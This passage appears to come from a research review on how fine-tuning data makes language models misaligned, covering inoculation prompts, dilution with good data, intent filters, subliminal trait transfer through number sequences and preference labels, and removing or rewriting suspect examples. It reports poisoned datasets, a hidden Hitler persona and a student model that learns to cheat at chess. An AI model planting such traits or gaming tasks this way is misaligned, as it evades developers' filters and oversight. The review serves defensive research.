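| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, reasoning first, with the reasoning deleted | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, reasoning first, with the reasoning kept | 3.1% |

GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers also showed no misalignment under two prompts that resembled the label. But training on its own answers didn't help Qwen3-32B, so the method isn't a dependable fix. For DeepSeek, most of the improvement came before the researchers put the reasoning back, so something about the answers or their format also helped. The reasoning may add another explanation for the wrong answers, such as that the user wants them. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning.

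Applying the method earlier in training hasn't removed the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marks unsafe examples with an invented token in a stage before fine-tuning. The resulting model scored 0.21 for misalignment by default and 0.51 when the prompt included the token's cue. The score often rose even when the prompt negated the cue.

### Diluting bad examples

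A simpler approach is to add so many good examples that the bad ones hardly matter. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with helpful answers to everyday requests. They tested the models on the standard questions, then on the same questions with an instruction to format the answer like code.

| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, standard | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, standard | GPT-4.1, code format |
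|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A small share of good data seems to solve the problem on the standard questions, but in the code format, cutting the insecure share from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate by less than three percentage points. The helpful answers showed how the assistant behaves in conversation but gave little evidence of how it behaves when writing code. Imitation depends on the balance of examples within each context, and nearly all the examples in the code context were bad.

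This can happen even when the good and bad data have the same format. In another dataset, recipes for fish contained a poisonous ingredient and all the others were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o trained on them gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers changed a question about boredom on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The model's score on a general test of truthfulness didn't fall, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

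Training on good data after the bad data worked much better than mixing them. After further training on 10,000 helpful conversations, a GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time in the code format. This was about ten times its rate on the standard questions, but far below the rates for mixed data.

### What a filter can see

Unlike an outcome filter, an intent filter has to judge why someone wrote an example. A classifier for harmful aims could catch the poisoned recipes, because each one contains evidence of harmful intent, but a security check with a single missing line contains almost none.

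Evidence of intent may become clear only across many examples. In the earlier illustration with three types of programmer, one security hole raised the probability of malice to 15%, and three raised it to 68%. A filter that judges examples separately and removes those above 50% would keep all three, and a model trained on them could respond to the combined evidence. Judging each author's work as a whole would help if the developer knows who wrote each example.

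In some datasets, no single example is harmful. Dubiński and colleagues used one that combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Any one of these answers could also be true of other people. When a prompt used the same answer format as the 90 examples, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation usually suppressed this, but repeating the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. A second inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and the persona returned only under prompts very similar to that one.

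Tan and colleagues trained models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A harm filter would keep all of these examples, yet the models became broadly misaligned. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. This result is harder to explain as a hidden biography. The researchers suggest that the models treat the odd answers as evidence of ill will, although they may simply have learned to be contrary.

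Even a fairly accurate filter can leave enough bad data to matter. If 20% of a dataset is insecure code and a filter removes four-fifths of that code, about 5% of the remaining data is insecure. Dubiński and colleagues still found misaligned answers in the code format at that share.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering by content fails if the data carries a trait without mentioning it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe the set-up in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and have it continue random sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers, then train a student model on the rest. The student often comes to prefer owls too.

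When Tan and colleagues repeated this with about 30,000 examples, the share of GPT-4.1's answers that named the owl as its favourite animal rose from 10% to 25%. Inoculation prompts about loving owls and about hating owls both prevented the rise, but one about loving birds did not. The student may therefore have learned that owls are important instead of learning the teacher's preference for them.

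More complex traits, including competence and a willingness to cheat, can also pass through unrelated data. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer general requests, and removed anything related to counting or spelling. A student trained on 11,000 of these answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on letter counting, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. In another experiment, they altered a teacher's activations so that it cheated in a chess task that can be won only by cheating. A student trained on number sequences the altered teacher generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%. Students of teachers without this tendency did so in at most 7.3%.

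These results depend on several conditions:

- **A shared starting model.** Transfer through numbers is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. Feng and colleagues found some transfer between different models, but it was weak. Stronger transfer occurs when the teacher answers ordinary requests, but such answers often retain faint traces of the trait that a careful reader can find.
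- **A similar prompt.** Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves. In one set-up, the student named the wolf 97.9% of the time when the system prompt matched the one in training, and 13.0% when there was none.
- **Suitable training settings.** Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. Feng and colleagues corrected this by adjusting the learning rate for each size of add-on and using more data. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, full fine-tuning led the student to name cats 3% of the time, and the smallest add-on 87%. With 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.
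- **Enough information from the teacher.** The chess students trained on the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, not just the tokens it chose. A student learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network only with this extra information.

For each case, Feng and colleagues report results from the learning rate that produced the most transfer, so their figures show how much transfer is possible more than how much is typical. They also found that limiting how much training can change a model tends to strengthen the transfer, although one might expect it to protect the model.

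Preference labels and filters can also carry traits. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a judge's preference for an animal can pass to a model trained on the judge's choices between answers. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) had a small model score 740,000 existing comparisons by how well they fitted an instruction to be sycophantic or malicious, then kept the 25,000 that scored highest. Training on either selection increased the chosen trait in five models, four of them unrelated to the scoring model. Although the selection was deliberate, the result means that a developer who uses a model to choose data also has to consider that model's aims.

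Examining a dataset as a whole can reveal what its separate examples hide. Hu and colleagues search for the system prompt s that makes all the answers most probable under the original model:

minimise over s: average of −log π₀(y | x, s)

They prove that, with enough data and under mild conditions, the best prompt is the one the teacher received. The observer has a copy of the teacher and so knows how it turns an instruction into answers, which removes the usual ambiguity between goals and planners. In practice, the search identified the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 runs. A language model that examined samples of the data and proposed prompts identified it in none. The search was less reliable when the researchers had changed the teacher's activations instead of its instructions, because there may be no prompt that describes such a change exactly. With data from people, the observer has no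 exact copy of the author to test.

### Removing, relabelling and rewriting

Once a developer suspects an example, they can remove it, relabel it or rewrite it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) reports six experiments. In each, 95% of the training answers combined something wanted with something unwanted, such as technical vocabulary with harmful financial advice, and the other 5% were clean. The researchers had clean versions of all the answers, so training on those shows what perfect rewriting could achieve.

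| Treatment | Effect on the wanted trait | Effect on the unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 95% | Much weaker, because few examples remain | No examples left to copy |
| Relabel every example | Partly kept | Lower, but returns under some unrelated prompts |
| Relabel the 95% and repeat the clean 5% more often under varied prompts | Nearly as strong as with rewriting | Much lower than with ordinary relabelling |
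| Rewrite the 95% | Strong | Lowest on average across prompts |

Training longer on the clean 5% alone strengthened the wanted trait but made many answers unusable. The combined treatment in the third row avoided this problem. It also caused less emergent misalignment than ordinary inoculation in all three experiments with harmful advice. Most of the wanted traits concerned style or content, such as writing in French, so the results are only a rough guide to complex skills.

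Treating bad examples as clean greatly increased the unwanted behaviour, while inoculating clean examples by mistake did little damage. Wichers and colleagues likewise found no significant loss of performance on the main tasks when they inoculated clean data, although the model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions. A developer who can't tell an honest mistake from sabotage therefore risks less by relabelling both than by trusting both. Inoculation can still have side effects. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that it suppresses accompanying traits more strongly when the loss also covers the prompt.

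Removing the program whose security check is missing a line also removes everything else the model could learn from it. Relabelling the program keeps that material, along with an example of how such a vulnerability works, which is useful for finding others, but the model may still leave the line out. Rewriting the program adds the line. An honest but forgetful programmer would have wanted this, and it also removes a vulnerability left by a saboteur, so nobody has to decide which of them wrote the program. However, someone has to know the correct line, and if a model does the rewriting, its own traits may pass into the data.
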